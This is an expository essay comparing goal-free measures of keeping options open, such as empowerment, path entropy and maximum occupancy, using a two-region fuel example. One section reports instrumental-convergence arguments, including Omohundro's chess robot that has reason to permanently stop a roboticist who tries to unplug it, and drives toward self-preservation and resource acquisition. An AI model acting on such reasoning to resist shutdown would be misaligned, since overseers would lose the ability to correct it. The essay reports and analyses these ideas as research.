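# Irreversible gains and commitment: why measures of keeping options open disagree

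## What it means to keep options open, and when giving them up may pay

An agent keeps its options open when it acts so that many different futures stay within its reach. Keeping options open is old advice and mostly sound. In the past two decades, researchers in artificial life, physics and machine learning have developed several rival measures that rank situations by how much an agent could still do from them, regardless of what the agent wants. But some choices fit the advice badly, because they permanently close off futures and still leave the agent better placed.

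Suppose a traveller is camped in a poor valley with one can of fuel. Burning the fuel would take the truck over the pass into richer country, which has water and far more ground to cover but no more fuel. While the can is full, the traveller can still choose either place. Once it has been used to cross the pass, the traveller can't return to the valley. Now suppose a commander marches an army across a river and burns the bridge behind it, so the army can no longer retreat. The enemy can see the bridge burning and now has to reckon with soldiers who will fight to the end, so it may prefer to leave.

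The traveller's gain comes from the land and would exist even if nobody else did, while the commander's comes from how the loss affects another party's plans. A move like the traveller's is an *irreversible gain*, one that the agent cannot undo and that closes some futures but opens others or adds resources or capability. The commander's is a *commitment*, which removes or penalises some of the agent's own later actions so that the agent cannot, or will not, take them. Can either count as a good move under a score that favours open options? And when two scores disagree, what differences in their construction explain it?

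Some animals also give up options permanently. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for good and then digests part of its own brain. An animal that will never move again has less need to process information, so it loses less by giving up part of its brain.

### States, moves and what an agent cannot undo

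Much of the formal work uses Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of *states*, each a full description of the agent's situation; the *actions* open to the agent in each state; and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such as whether the can is full.

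A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A *reward* is a number assigned to a state that measures how well the state serves the agent's goal. The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.9, but only about a tenth of one per cent when γ is 0.5, so at the lower rate the agent hardly looks past its next few moves.

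The *reachable set* of a state contains every state the agent could get to from it by some sequence of actions. A move is *reversible* if the old state is in the reachable set of the new one, and *irreversible* otherwise. A *terminal* state is one that no action leads out of. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, uses the related term "absorbing states" for those that leave little or no room to vary one's actions, and gives death as the example. An irreversible move need not lead to a terminal or absorbing state. The traveller cannot return to the valley, for example, but may still roam elsewhere for years.

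When the goal is known, irreversibility needs no special treatment. Suppose that the valley gives a reward of 1 at every step, that the crossing takes one step and gives no reward, and that the country beyond gives 2 at every step after that. With discount factor γ, staying is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − γ). Crossing is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), so it is better whenever γ is above one half. Neither value includes a separate penalty for being unable to return. Losing the valley matters only because of the rewards the traveller would have collected there, so a traveller who would never have gone back loses nothing when the road closes. The difficulty starts when we want to judge whether crossing leaves the traveller better placed without a specified goal.

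### Reversibility, options, resources and leverage

"Keeping options open" can refer to any of four things, which often occur together and which the scores weigh differently.

Reversibility means being able to return to an earlier state. Someone can have full reversibility and still have very few options, as a prisoner pacing a cell can undo every step but has almost nowhere to go.

An *option* is a future that the agent could still bring about. The number of options is a count of these futures, so it can be large even when the agent can't undo its choice and has little influence over anything. For example, a painter who may cover one wall in any of ten thousand greys, using paint that never comes off, has ten thousand options.

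Resources are stocks that actions draw on, such as fuel, money or energy. Having a resource may not add any options, as when there is plenty of fuel but the engine that would burn it is wrecked.

*Leverage* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether or not the agent can recover earlier states. The chair of a divided council who holds the casting vote on going to war has two options, owns no relevant stock and cannot take the vote back, but the two outcomes are very different. A bare MDP does not record how the painter and the chair differ, because it lists states as distinct but has no measure of how different they are. A score that only counts states will therefore treat ten thousand greys as a very wide range.

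People can also easily confuse leverage with good fortune. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which compares measures of power, describes a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does. The agent is lucky but has no control, yet POWER, a well-known measure that averages over possible goals, gives the state a high score.

Having more options is also not always better. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that more options take more deliberation, and that an agent with more options than its neighbours may attract resentment and competition, so it can be rational to ask for a curated list. Simple MDPs leave out these drawbacks. They assume a lone agent that finds the best action instantly and without effort, so an extra option never hurts because the agent can ignore it. The commander's bridge also falls outside this idealised setting, because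 the enemy responds to the options the commander has.

### Scoring variety without naming a goal

The idea that variety of action is valuable comes partly from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, formulated the *law of requisite variety* for regulators, meaning anything that has to hold some important quantity steady against disturbances. Suppose that any single response gives different results for different disturbances. To keep the result constant, a regulator then needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. With three responses and nine disturbances, there will be at least three different results.

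On a logarithmic scale the division turns into a subtraction, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety left in the quantities that matter, V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses, and K is the amount that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather. Principia Cybernetica Web then advises that a system should always try to maximise its internal variety, because it may meet an unlimited variety of disturbances. This advice goes further than the inequality. The same page describes a bacterium that copes well with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

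Ashby's regulator exists to keep certain quantities within bounds, and variety is worth having for that purpose. Later writers valued variety without tying it to such a purpose. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster wrote, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices." *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) quotes this line in explaining empowerment, a score of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses.

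Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use everyday preferences to explain why such a score would be useful. Most people say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in sight and without comparing whole lives lived with and without one. People likewise prefer being rich to being poor, and free to being imprisoned, before they have any particular plan. Salge and colleagues call the common element "preparedness" and treat it as a stand-in for later success. They want a measure of what an agent could change, whether or not the agent ever changes it. The agent should be able to compute it from its immediate surroundings, without being given a task, and it should apply in the same way to money in a bank, rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. They also suggest that evolved creatures behave as if they were maximising this quantity, but they offer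 this as a hypothesis and say the evidence is not conclusive.

The corkscrew is an easy example because, in the story, owning one has no downside. Salge and colleagues add the condition that everything else is equal, which isn't true for the traveller. Keeping the can full leaves the traveller prepared now, but the traveller has to burn fuel to reach better country and be prepared later.

Some recent statements of the view drop the proviso. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) holds that empowered agents should avoid terminal states and also "trajectories expected to diminish future optionality more generally". Whether the crossing is such a trajectory depends on which options one counts and when. The traveller loses the valley and the chance to choose between regions, but gains everything within reach on the other side. The same paper notes that the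 time horizon over which an agent evaluates its empowerment significantly affects its behaviour, so one cannot apply the advice to the traveller without first choosing a horizon.

### What the convergence thesis lists

A separate argument starts from goals instead of their absence and reaches similar-sounding conclusions. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a rational system will develop subgoals about resources whatever its other goals, because most goals require resources and having more of them usually allows better outcomes. Omohundro calls these subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that the system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and sorts them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and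 self-improvement.

Bostrom states the thesis in terms of probability. Attaining any of several things would raise the chance that an agent's goal is realised, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

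Neither list includes reversibility, though a few entries come close. Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly and disperse copies of themselves, which would let them recover from a loss, and self-preservation keeps an agent out of a terminal state. But these measures are useful because they let the agent keep working towards its goal, and the same reason often favours irreversible moves. Omohundro's running example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop that person permanently. Efficiency improvements, in Omohundro's account, use resources once and bring benefits over the system's whole lifetime, as in the traveller's bargain. In Bostrom's account, an agent will even give up goal-content integrity when it can gain by changing its goals to make a credible commitment.

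These lists support the prediction that agents will avoid irreversible moves only if we also assume that the futures a move closes would have served more goals, or served them better, than the futures it opens. That assumption is plausible for death, since a dead agent can do nothing more for most of the goals it might have had, but it may well be false for the traveller.

The lists do not show that the traveller should cross, either. Bostrom allows that agents who cannot easily acquire resources may often find it not worth investing what they have to get more. More generally, Gallow separates the claim that having a resource would be valuable from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. A billion dollars would help with most people's projects, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail. Similarly, the trip to the richer country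 could fail to be worth making even if that country is a better place to be for nearly every goal.

### The two-region example

The scores are easier to compare when they are applied to the same small world. This world has a home region with four places and a far region with nine. The agent starts at one of the home places with the world's only store of fuel. In one step it can stay where it is or move to any other place in its region, and neither uses fuel. From any home place it can also cross to the far region, which takes one step, uses all the fuel and always brings the agent to the same place, called the entry. No action leads from the far region back home.

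Every action has exactly one result. At home, with fuel, the agent has five actions: stay, move to one of three other places, or cross. In the far region it has nine: stay, or move to one of eight other places. The example has no terminal states or other agents, and it does not specify the rewards.

It comes in three versions.

| Version | Fuel | Home places | Far places | After one step spent at home |
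|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | Keeps indefinitely | 4 | 9 | The agent can still cross |
| Expiring | Spoils unless used on the first step | 4 | 9 | The agent can never cross |
| Losing | Keeps indefinitely | 4 | 2 | The agent can still cross |

In the lasting version, the agent can cross now, after a hundred steps, or never, so waiting keeps both regions within reach. In the expiring version, the state must also record whether the fuel is still good, and if the agent spends the first step at home, it can never reach the far region. Staying is then as irreversible as crossing, so the rule "avoid irreversible moves" doesn't help the agent choose between them.

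The losing version is a control. In it, the agent gives up four places and the choice between regions, and gets two places in return. A score might favour crossing in the lasting version because it leads to richer ground or merely because it spends fuel, and the losing version helps distinguish these explanations.

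## Empowerment: counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) measures an agent's options by treating its world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it by sensing the state that follows. The channel carries a lot of information when different actions reliably lead to different states, and none when the same thing happens whatever the agent does. *Empowerment* is the most information the channel could carry. Klyubin and colleagues meant it to generalise mobility, the number of moves open to a player, which is a powerful guide to good positions in board games such as Othello.

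The amount of information has an exact definition. Suppose an observer is trying to guess which state an agent will end up in. The observer's uncertainty, or *entropy*, is one bit if two states are equally likely, two bits for four states and three for eight. Now tell the observer what the agent did. The average drop in uncertainty is the *mutual information* between the actions and the result:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

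Here A is the action sequence, S is the resulting state, H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about S before learning A, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If an agent has four keys and each opens a different door, the mutual information can reach two bits, but it is zero if a random door opens whichever key the agent uses.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each action, which says more about its habits than about its situation. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the highest value over every possible way of mixing the actions:

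Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum is the *channel capacity*, Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy line can reliably carry. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can step in four directions or stay put, and stepping into a wall leaves it where it is. In a corner, three of the five actions therefore have the same result, so only three results are possible. An agent that chose all five actions equally often would send 1.37 bits, but one that made the three results equally likely would send log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

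In a deterministic world, endpoint empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of end states the agent can reach. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is highest when all N end states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing one sequence for each end state and picking among those sequences with equal probability. A terminal state such as death has only one possible future state, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid dying even without a penalty for death.

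The mix of actions that achieves the maximum is used only to score a state. To choose an action, an empowerment-driven agent typically scores each state its next action could lead to and picks the action that leads to the highest score.

### Holding the fuel for ever

In the lasting version of the two-region example, the agent compares its score after a step spent at home with its score after crossing.

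| Steps ahead | Home, with fuel | Entry to the far region | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 end states, 2.32 bits | 9 end states, 3.17 bits | Crossing |
| Two or more | 13 end states, 3.70 bits | 9 end states, 3.17 bits | Staying |

With one step, the agent at home can reach only the four home places and the entry. With two, it can cross and then move to any far place, so it can reach all thirteen places. Klyubin and colleagues expected such jumps wherever a longer horizon includes something new, such as an object the agent can push.

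An agent that looks two or more steps ahead will stay. On the next step it faces the same two numbers, so it stays again. After a thousand steps, its score still includes nine far places it has never visited. Home scores so well because the agent can cross from there, but an agent that follows the score never crosses.

Holding the fuel is sensible if someone will give the agent a task tomorrow that might lie in either region. But if no task ever arrives, the agent stays in the poorer region for its whole existence to preserve a choice it never makes. Endpoint empowerment can't distinguish these cases because it has no term for what the agent gets from using an option.

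The other two versions show that the measure has no general bias against irreversible moves. In the expiring version, spending one step at home spoils the fuel and leaves four places, which scores 2 bits. Crossing scores 3.17 bits, so the agent crosses at every horizon. In the losing version, the far region has two places and scores 1 bit, while home scores 2.32 bits at one step and 2.58 at longer horizons, so the agent stays. The horizon changes the agent's choice only in the lasting version, where the option to cross remains available.

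The horizon is hard to choose in other worlds too. Salge and colleagues point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a locked room can score the same as one in an open field if no wall is right beside it. With a hundred-step horizon in a small maze, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores the same and the agent has no reason to prefer one. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know and can do everything see no structure in the world to guide them.

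### Noise, sensors and budgets

When actions have uncertain results, counting end states is no longer enough. Suppose a truck has four possible destinations, but its loose steering takes it to the intended one only 70 per cent of the time and to each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. Counting destinations would give 2 bits. But even someone who knows where the driver was heading has 1.36 bits of uncertainty about where the truck will end up, so the capacity is only 0.64 bits. If the driver permanently welds the steering joint and the steering becomes perfectly reliable, capacity rises to 2 bits. A count of states would miss this irreversible gain because the truck can still reach only the same four destinations.

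Noise can also reduce a large region's empowerment to zero. This would happen in the far region if the wind dropped the traveller at a random one of its nine places, whichever way the traveller set out. When actions only partly determine the outcome, researchers usually compute capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a mix of actions and repeatedly shifts weight towards those whose results differ most from the average.

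Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an experiment in which empowerment depends on stored energy. Every action would use energy, and below a critical level the agent's motor control would become noisy or some actions would stop working. Running low would then reduce empowerment, giving the agent a reason to recharge even though its score has no separate term for energy. So far this is only an experimental design.

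Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Salge and colleagues illustrate the effect of sensing with an agent that can push a box around an open grid. If the agent senses only its own position, every square scores the same. If it also senses the box, it can still do only the same things to the world, but squares near the box score higher because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places.

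A coarser sensor changes the traveller's one-step choice. If the traveller can tell only which region it is in, home has two possible outcomes (1 bit) and the far region has one (0 bits), so staying scores higher at every horizon. A finer sensor that also shows the fuel gauge changes nothing in the example as it stands, because the can is always full at home and always empty beyond the pass. But if the traveller could also pour the fuel away, an empty can at each of the four home places would add four outcomes, raising the two-step count at home from 13 to 17. With a larger tank, every amount left over would count separately, so the score would rise with the number of ways the traveller could waste fuel.

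A budget offers a more direct way to represent stored resources. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), each action has a cost c, the starting state has a stock r, and an action sequence counts only if the agent can pay for all of it:

c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ r(s)

*Budget-limited empowerment*, which Tsiokos calls feasible empowerment, is the channel capacity over the sequences that pass this test. All else equal, a larger stock cannot lower it, because every sequence that was available before remains available. But extra stock adds nothing if it makes no new outcome reachable. In the two-region example, where only crossing uses fuel and no agent can cross twice, the budget doesn't change any of the scores.

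Tsiokos acknowledges that checking only the initial stock can give the wrong count when the agent can replenish it. This matters for irreversible gains, many of which are investments. Suppose that crossing uses one unit, each move in the far region also uses one, and staying put and moving around at home use none. The traveller starts with one unit and finds ten more at the entry, so it could cross, refill and go anywhere. The test rules this out because crossing and then moving uses two units, more than the initial stock. If we count only places, home has five outcomes at any horizon, or 2.32 bits, while the entry with ten units in hand has nine, or 3.17 bits. The traveller therefore crosses at every horizon. If the test instead checked the stock at each step, home would again have thirteen outcomes for any horizon beyond one step, and the traveller would stay. It crosses under the initial-stock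 test only because that test undercounts the outcomes it could reach from home.

Tsiokos also shows that a modelling error can easily make an agent appear to have empowerment it lacks. In a small ring-shaped world, measured empowerment was 1 bit when the model wrongly treated a schedule outside the agent's control as the agent's choice, and 0 bits when the model was correct.

### The route as well as the destination

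Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, argue that endpoint empowerment can mismeasure control even in small deterministic worlds. In an appendix, they object that the choice of horizon n is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent's discount rate. A longer horizon doesn't always help, because in one of their examples the score depends on whether n is odd or even and so never converges.

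The same thing would happen in a hotel where the lobby leads to eight rooms, each room leads only back to the lobby, and guests must move at every step. A guest who starts in the lobby could be in any of the eight rooms after an odd number of steps, so empowerment is 3 bits. After an even number, the guest must be back in the lobby, so empowerment is 0. The two-region example avoids this problem because the agent can always stay where it is.

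Turner and colleagues also object that the score ignores everything before the final state. Suppose a walker chooses one of two roads today and arrives in one of two towns tomorrow. In one country each road leads to its own town, while in another both roads lead to both towns. The walker has two possible positions after each step in either country, so endpoint empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon in both. But in the second country the walker can take the prettier road and still choose the better town, whereas in the first the choice of road also settles the town. Turner and colleagues' own pair of examples similarly places one reward along the way and another at the end, and only one of the two environments lets the agent maximise both independently.

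They suggest fixing this by measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole trajectory of states. Klyubin and colleagues had already mentioned a related variant, in which the agent starts reading its sensors before it has finished acting, but did not pursue it. Belikov notes that trajectory empowerment is always at least as large as endpoint empowerment, because the end state is part of the trajectory. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version that also lets the agent choose each action based on what has happened so far. In a deterministic world, this version equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

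The repair works in the country with open roads, where the walker now has four courses instead of two. It also stops the hotel's score from falling back to zero. In the two-region example, it reverses the result at longer horizons. From home, the agent has four first steps that keep it there, each with five possible second steps, and one that crosses, with nine. The total is 4 × 5 + 9 = 29 two-step courses, or 4.86 bits. From the entry there are 9 × 9 = 81, or 6.34 bits. Crossing therefore scores higher, and it still does at longer horizons because the number of courses grows faster in the far region.

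Counting whole trajectories is not clearly better, though. The 81 courses include shuttling back and forth between two places, and each variation counts as much as a journey to somewhere new. Someone who wanted to visit one particular place and stay there would not benefit from most of them. Belikov warns that an empowerment-driven agent may become stuck flipping a switch with many settings, and counting whole trajectories gives such a switch even more weight. Salge and colleagues describe a related problem with sensors that record every past action. Every action sequence then counts as a different outcome, so if the agent has the same actions everywhere, every state gets the same score. A full record of states is often close to a record of actions. Counting trajectories also still requires choosing a horizon and ignores the discount rate, which is one reason Turner and colleagues prefer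 a measure based on reward.

### Agents in worlds they could alter for good

Two sets of experiments let empowerment-driven agents make irreversible changes. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani placed an agent in a small world of earth blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. Its twelve actions let it move, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. To score a state, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of fifteen actions and counted how many different locations it ended up in. The outcome did not include the arrangement of the blocks. The agent had a perfect model of the world and always took the action that led to the highest estimated score.

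In the first experiment, the researchers gave this decision rule to three bodies, in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five levels. One body could climb a single block, one couldn't climb and one could fly. After 1,000 actions, the climbing agent had typically dug down and used the earth to build staircases.

The agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because if it dug down, it could never get back up and would have fewer locations within reach. But its score on the surface still included the places it could reach by digging. The fuel-holding agent's score likewise includes an option that the agent can't use while following the score.

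The study mentions a variant, sustainable empowerment, that would remove these unused options from the score by counting only the states from which the agent could return to its starting state. In the lasting version of the two-region example, four places would count at home (2 bits) and nine in the far region (3.17 bits), so the agent would cross at every horizon. In the losing version, it would stay, because home would score 2 bits and the far region 1 bit. An agent that maximizes a measure that counts only reversible options can therefore make an irreversible move, as long as it has more such options afterward.

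The flying agent made irreversible gains. It usually dug down through the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks it removed. This was permanent because no action could create new earth, but a flying agent has no use for earth, and each missing block gave it more room to move. The result depends on the sensor, because if the score had also counted different arrangements of blocks, destroying a block would have eliminated some of the outcomes counted.

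Salge, Glackin and Polani then added lava, which killed any agent next to it. In a world divided by a stream of lava, nearly all the agents immediately built a bridge to the larger side. They did this without planning the whole project, because picking up a block, carrying it and putting it down each raised the score slightly. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would give anything up, because the agent could walk back over the bridge.

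A third world comes closer to the expiring version, because lava spread across the surface and an agent that waited had less ground left. Most often the agent built a small island. The next most common response was digging a hole, covering it and excavating tunnels underneath, and some agents stopped the lava with a dam and trench. An agent that went underground had a very low score when it first dropped into its hole, but it ended up with more room to move than one on an island. No agent died in about 50 trials. Every run began with the same world, so the different responses came from the random sampling. Small errors in estimating the score could therefore lead to permanently different ways of surviving.

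Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, studied a puzzle based on Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so some pushes, such as one into a corner, are irreversible. In their puzzle, a single box blocked the doorway to another room, and the player had no goal. They expected that most people, if told to make four moves before learning their task, would start by clearing the doorway.

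The player could keep only two of the 256 possible four-step sequences. It grouped sequences that led to overlapping sets of futures, then kept the one from each group that it forecast would leave it able to do the most afterwards. Anthony and colleagues chose the limit of two to see whether the player would find both ways of clearing the doorway.

Anthony's thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, presents the puzzle as a demonstration that the method can pick strategically diverse actions, but this diversity depends heavily on how far ahead the player looks. With a forecast of three further steps, 48.1 per cent of 1,000 runs ended in one state and 47.2 per cent in another. With a forecast of five, 92.7 per cent ended in a single state.

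The Sokoban player also uses empowerment differently from the block-world agent when choosing what to do. The block-world agent compares the states that its next action could lead to, while the Sokoban player measures how much each action sequence adds to the range of outcomes it can reach from its current state. In the lasting version, with one step to choose now and one more to forecast, eight of the thirteen reachable places can be reached only by crossing first. A Sokoban player that could keep only one first move would therefore cross, whereas the block-world agent, with the same two-step horizon, would stay at home.

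## Path entropy: counting the courses the future can take

*Path entropy*, like trajectory empowerment, scores a state by the whole courses open from it, not only by where they end. It is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about everything the agent will do and everywhere it will go over some future period. When N courses are open and equally likely, path entropy is log₂ N. But it also includes uncertainty that the agent's actions don't explain, so a random jolt can raise it as much as a free choice can.

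### A push towards more futures

In physics, an entropic force pushes a system towards conditions that can come about in more ways. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have more possible arrangements when the band is slack. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced arrangements at one moment with whole paths over a fixed time τ. For a system now in state x, they define the causal path entropy as

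S(x, τ) = −k Σ P(path | x) ln P(path | x)

The sum, strictly an integral, runs over every path the system could take up to time τ, and k is a physical constant that sets the units. The force equals the slope of S multiplied by a "temperature" T, so it points in the direction that increases path entropy fastest, and a larger T makes it stronger.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, since an upright pole can reach any other angle with little energy. In a puzzle modelled on tests of animal tool use, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside. In the last system, two discs in separate compartments pulled a string together and brought an object within reach of both.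 These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and the time horizon was long enough. For the pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time it takes to swing through a semicircle. None of the four systems had to permanently give up one set of paths to gain another.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force in these examples should be zero. Over discrete steps, path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. In the simulated systems, this uncertainty comes from random jostling that is equally strong everywhere, so each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. Every starting state therefore has the same path entropy, which leaves no gradient to produce a force.

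Shortening the steps doesn't help, because in continuous time the entropy becomes infinite. One can replace it with a relative entropy, but this requires a reference motion that Wissner-Gross and Freer never specify. Kappen also considered two ways of rescuing the results. Absorbing walls would make some starting points differ from others, but the simulations use elastic walls, which only mirror the particle's path. Variables hidden from the observer might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the box or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't seem to have published a reply. Researchers have continued to use the measure, and *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) treats it as a gauge of how diverse an agent's future options are.

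Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, offer a variant that leaves out uncontrolled variation. In their "kicked" version, the agent chooses only its first action, and the score is the most information that this action can carry about the trajectory that follows. They tested it on a pendulum with a weak motor, using a horizon of half a second. The agent swung the pendulum upright in about 10 seconds and held it there, while an agent using ordinary empowerment took about 13 seconds. The result suggests that a score which noise cannot inflate is enough to balance a pendulum, but it doesn't answer Kappen, because the variant is a form of empowerment and no longer measures path entropy.

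### Counting courses in the two regions

Wissner-Gross and Freer say the force also vanishes when a system and its surroundings are deterministic. They are in the two-region example, so any uncertainty there has to come from the agent's choices. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) adapts the principle to branching trees of options and gives every available path the same probability, so path entropy depends only on the number of paths.

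From the entry to the far region there are 9^n courses of n steps. From home, four first steps keep the agent there with N(n−1) courses still to come, and one first step crosses and leaves 9^(n−1). So in the lasting version, where the fuel keeps, the count at home obeys

N(n) = 4N(n−1) + 9^(n−1), with N(0) = 1

In the expiring version, an agent that has spent its first step at home has only 4^n courses.

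| Steps ahead | Entry to the far region | Home, fuel still good | Lead of crossing | Home, fuel spoiled | Lead of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 5 | 0.85 bits | 4 | 1.17 bits |
| Two | 81 | 29 | 1.48 bits | 16 | 2.34 bits |
| Three | 729 | 197 | 1.89 bits | 64 | 3.51 bits |
| Ten | 3.49 billion | 698 million | 2.32 bits | 1.05 million | 11.70 bits |

Crossing has the higher path entropy at every horizon in both versions, but its lead levels off when waiting only postpones the gain and grows without limit when waiting loses it. In the first case, the equation for home has the solution N(n) = (9^n + 4^(n+1))/5. As n grows, the second term becomes negligible and home has about a fifth as many courses as the entry, so the lead levels off at log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. This happens because an agent that waits may still cross and then have all the far region's variety for the rest of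 its time. When the fuel spoils, each additional step in the horizon adds log₂(9/4) = 1.17 bits to the lead.

The count doesn't always favour crossing. In the losing version, where the far region has two places, the agent has 22 two-step courses from home and 4 from the entry, so home scores higher.

If the agent instead picks its action uniformly at random at every step, some courses are likelier than others and the lead in the lasting version levels off at 4.24 bits, but the ranking stays the same. Kappen's way of splitting path entropy into steps explains why the score varies from place to place here. A step at home adds 2.32 bits and a step in the far region adds 3.17, whereas in the mechanical systems every place adds the same amount.

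### An agent that maximises occupancy

Comparing counts ranks the two regions without saying what an agent should do at each step. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, turn path entropy into a complete rule of behaviour, the *maximum occupancy principle*. Their agent has no goal except to spread itself over as many future courses of action and state as it can. The return from one course is

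R = −Σ γ^t ln[ π(aₜ | sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)^β ]

Here π is the probability with which the agent's policy picks the action, p is the probability with which the world then produces the next state, and γ is the discount rate. An unlikely action or an unlikely result has a small probability and so adds a large amount. Averaging over all the courses that the policy might produce gives the value of a state:

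V(s) = E Σ γ^t [ α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The weight α applies to the entropy of the agent's actions, and β to the entropy of what happens after it acts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that only a measure of this kind meets three conditions: rarer courses count for more, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a long course is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

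Because the parts add up, one can compute the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. An ordinary Bellman equation, the standard tool for this, uses only the best available action. The occupancy agent's equation is "soft", meaning that every action contributes and better ones contribute more:

V*(s) = α ln Σₐ exp{ [ β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ] / α }

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The best policy takes each action with probability proportional to its exponential term.

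Suppose that an occupancy agent in the lasting version counts only action entropy, so that α is 1 and β is 0. In the far region nine equally good actions give V_F = ln 9 + γV_F, and hence V_F = ln 9/(1 − γ). At home there are four ways to remain and one to cross:

exp(V_H) = 4 exp(γV_H) + exp(γV_F)

Let r = exp(V_F − V_H). Dividing through by exp(γV_F), which equals exp(V_F)/9, gives 9/r = 4/r^γ + 1. As γ approaches 1, this becomes 9/r = 4/r + 1, so r = 5. The chance of crossing is the last term's share of the sum, or r/9. A far-sighted occupancy agent at home therefore crosses with probability 5/9 at each step and makes each of the four home moves with probability 1/9. Crossing is five times as likely as any one home move because it leads to five times as many courses.

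On average, the occupancy agent crosses on about its second step, and fewer than two such agents in a hundred would still be at home after five steps. An agent that maximises endpoint empowerment over two or more steps never leaves. They differ because the occupancy agent's value depends on the courses its own policy will actually produce, so a crossing it would put off forever adds nothing.

The occupancy agent delays because leaving at an unpredictable moment adds variety to its paths, not because it judges waiting to be wise. The less weight it gives the future, the likelier it is to stay. Its chance of crossing is 48 per cent when γ is 0.9 and 29 per cent when γ is 0.5, and it falls towards 20 per cent as γ approaches zero. In the lasting version, staying only postpones the move. In the expiring version, an agent with γ at 0.9 crosses on the first step 99.7 per cent of the time, but one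 with γ at 0.5 does so only 36 per cent of the time and usually loses the far region permanently.

These figures depend heavily on how the modeller lists the actions. If the modeller added ten buttons at home that do nothing, endpoint empowerment wouldn't change, since no new place would come within reach. But the occupancy agent would have fourteen ways to remain at home against nine actions in the far region, and if it were far-sighted enough it would almost never cross. Measuring action entropy against a default of choosing evenly among the available actions removes the reward for having more of them, but it also removes the reason to go anywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the agent then becomes a random walker, which in the original example would cross one time in five.

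### Death, food and noise

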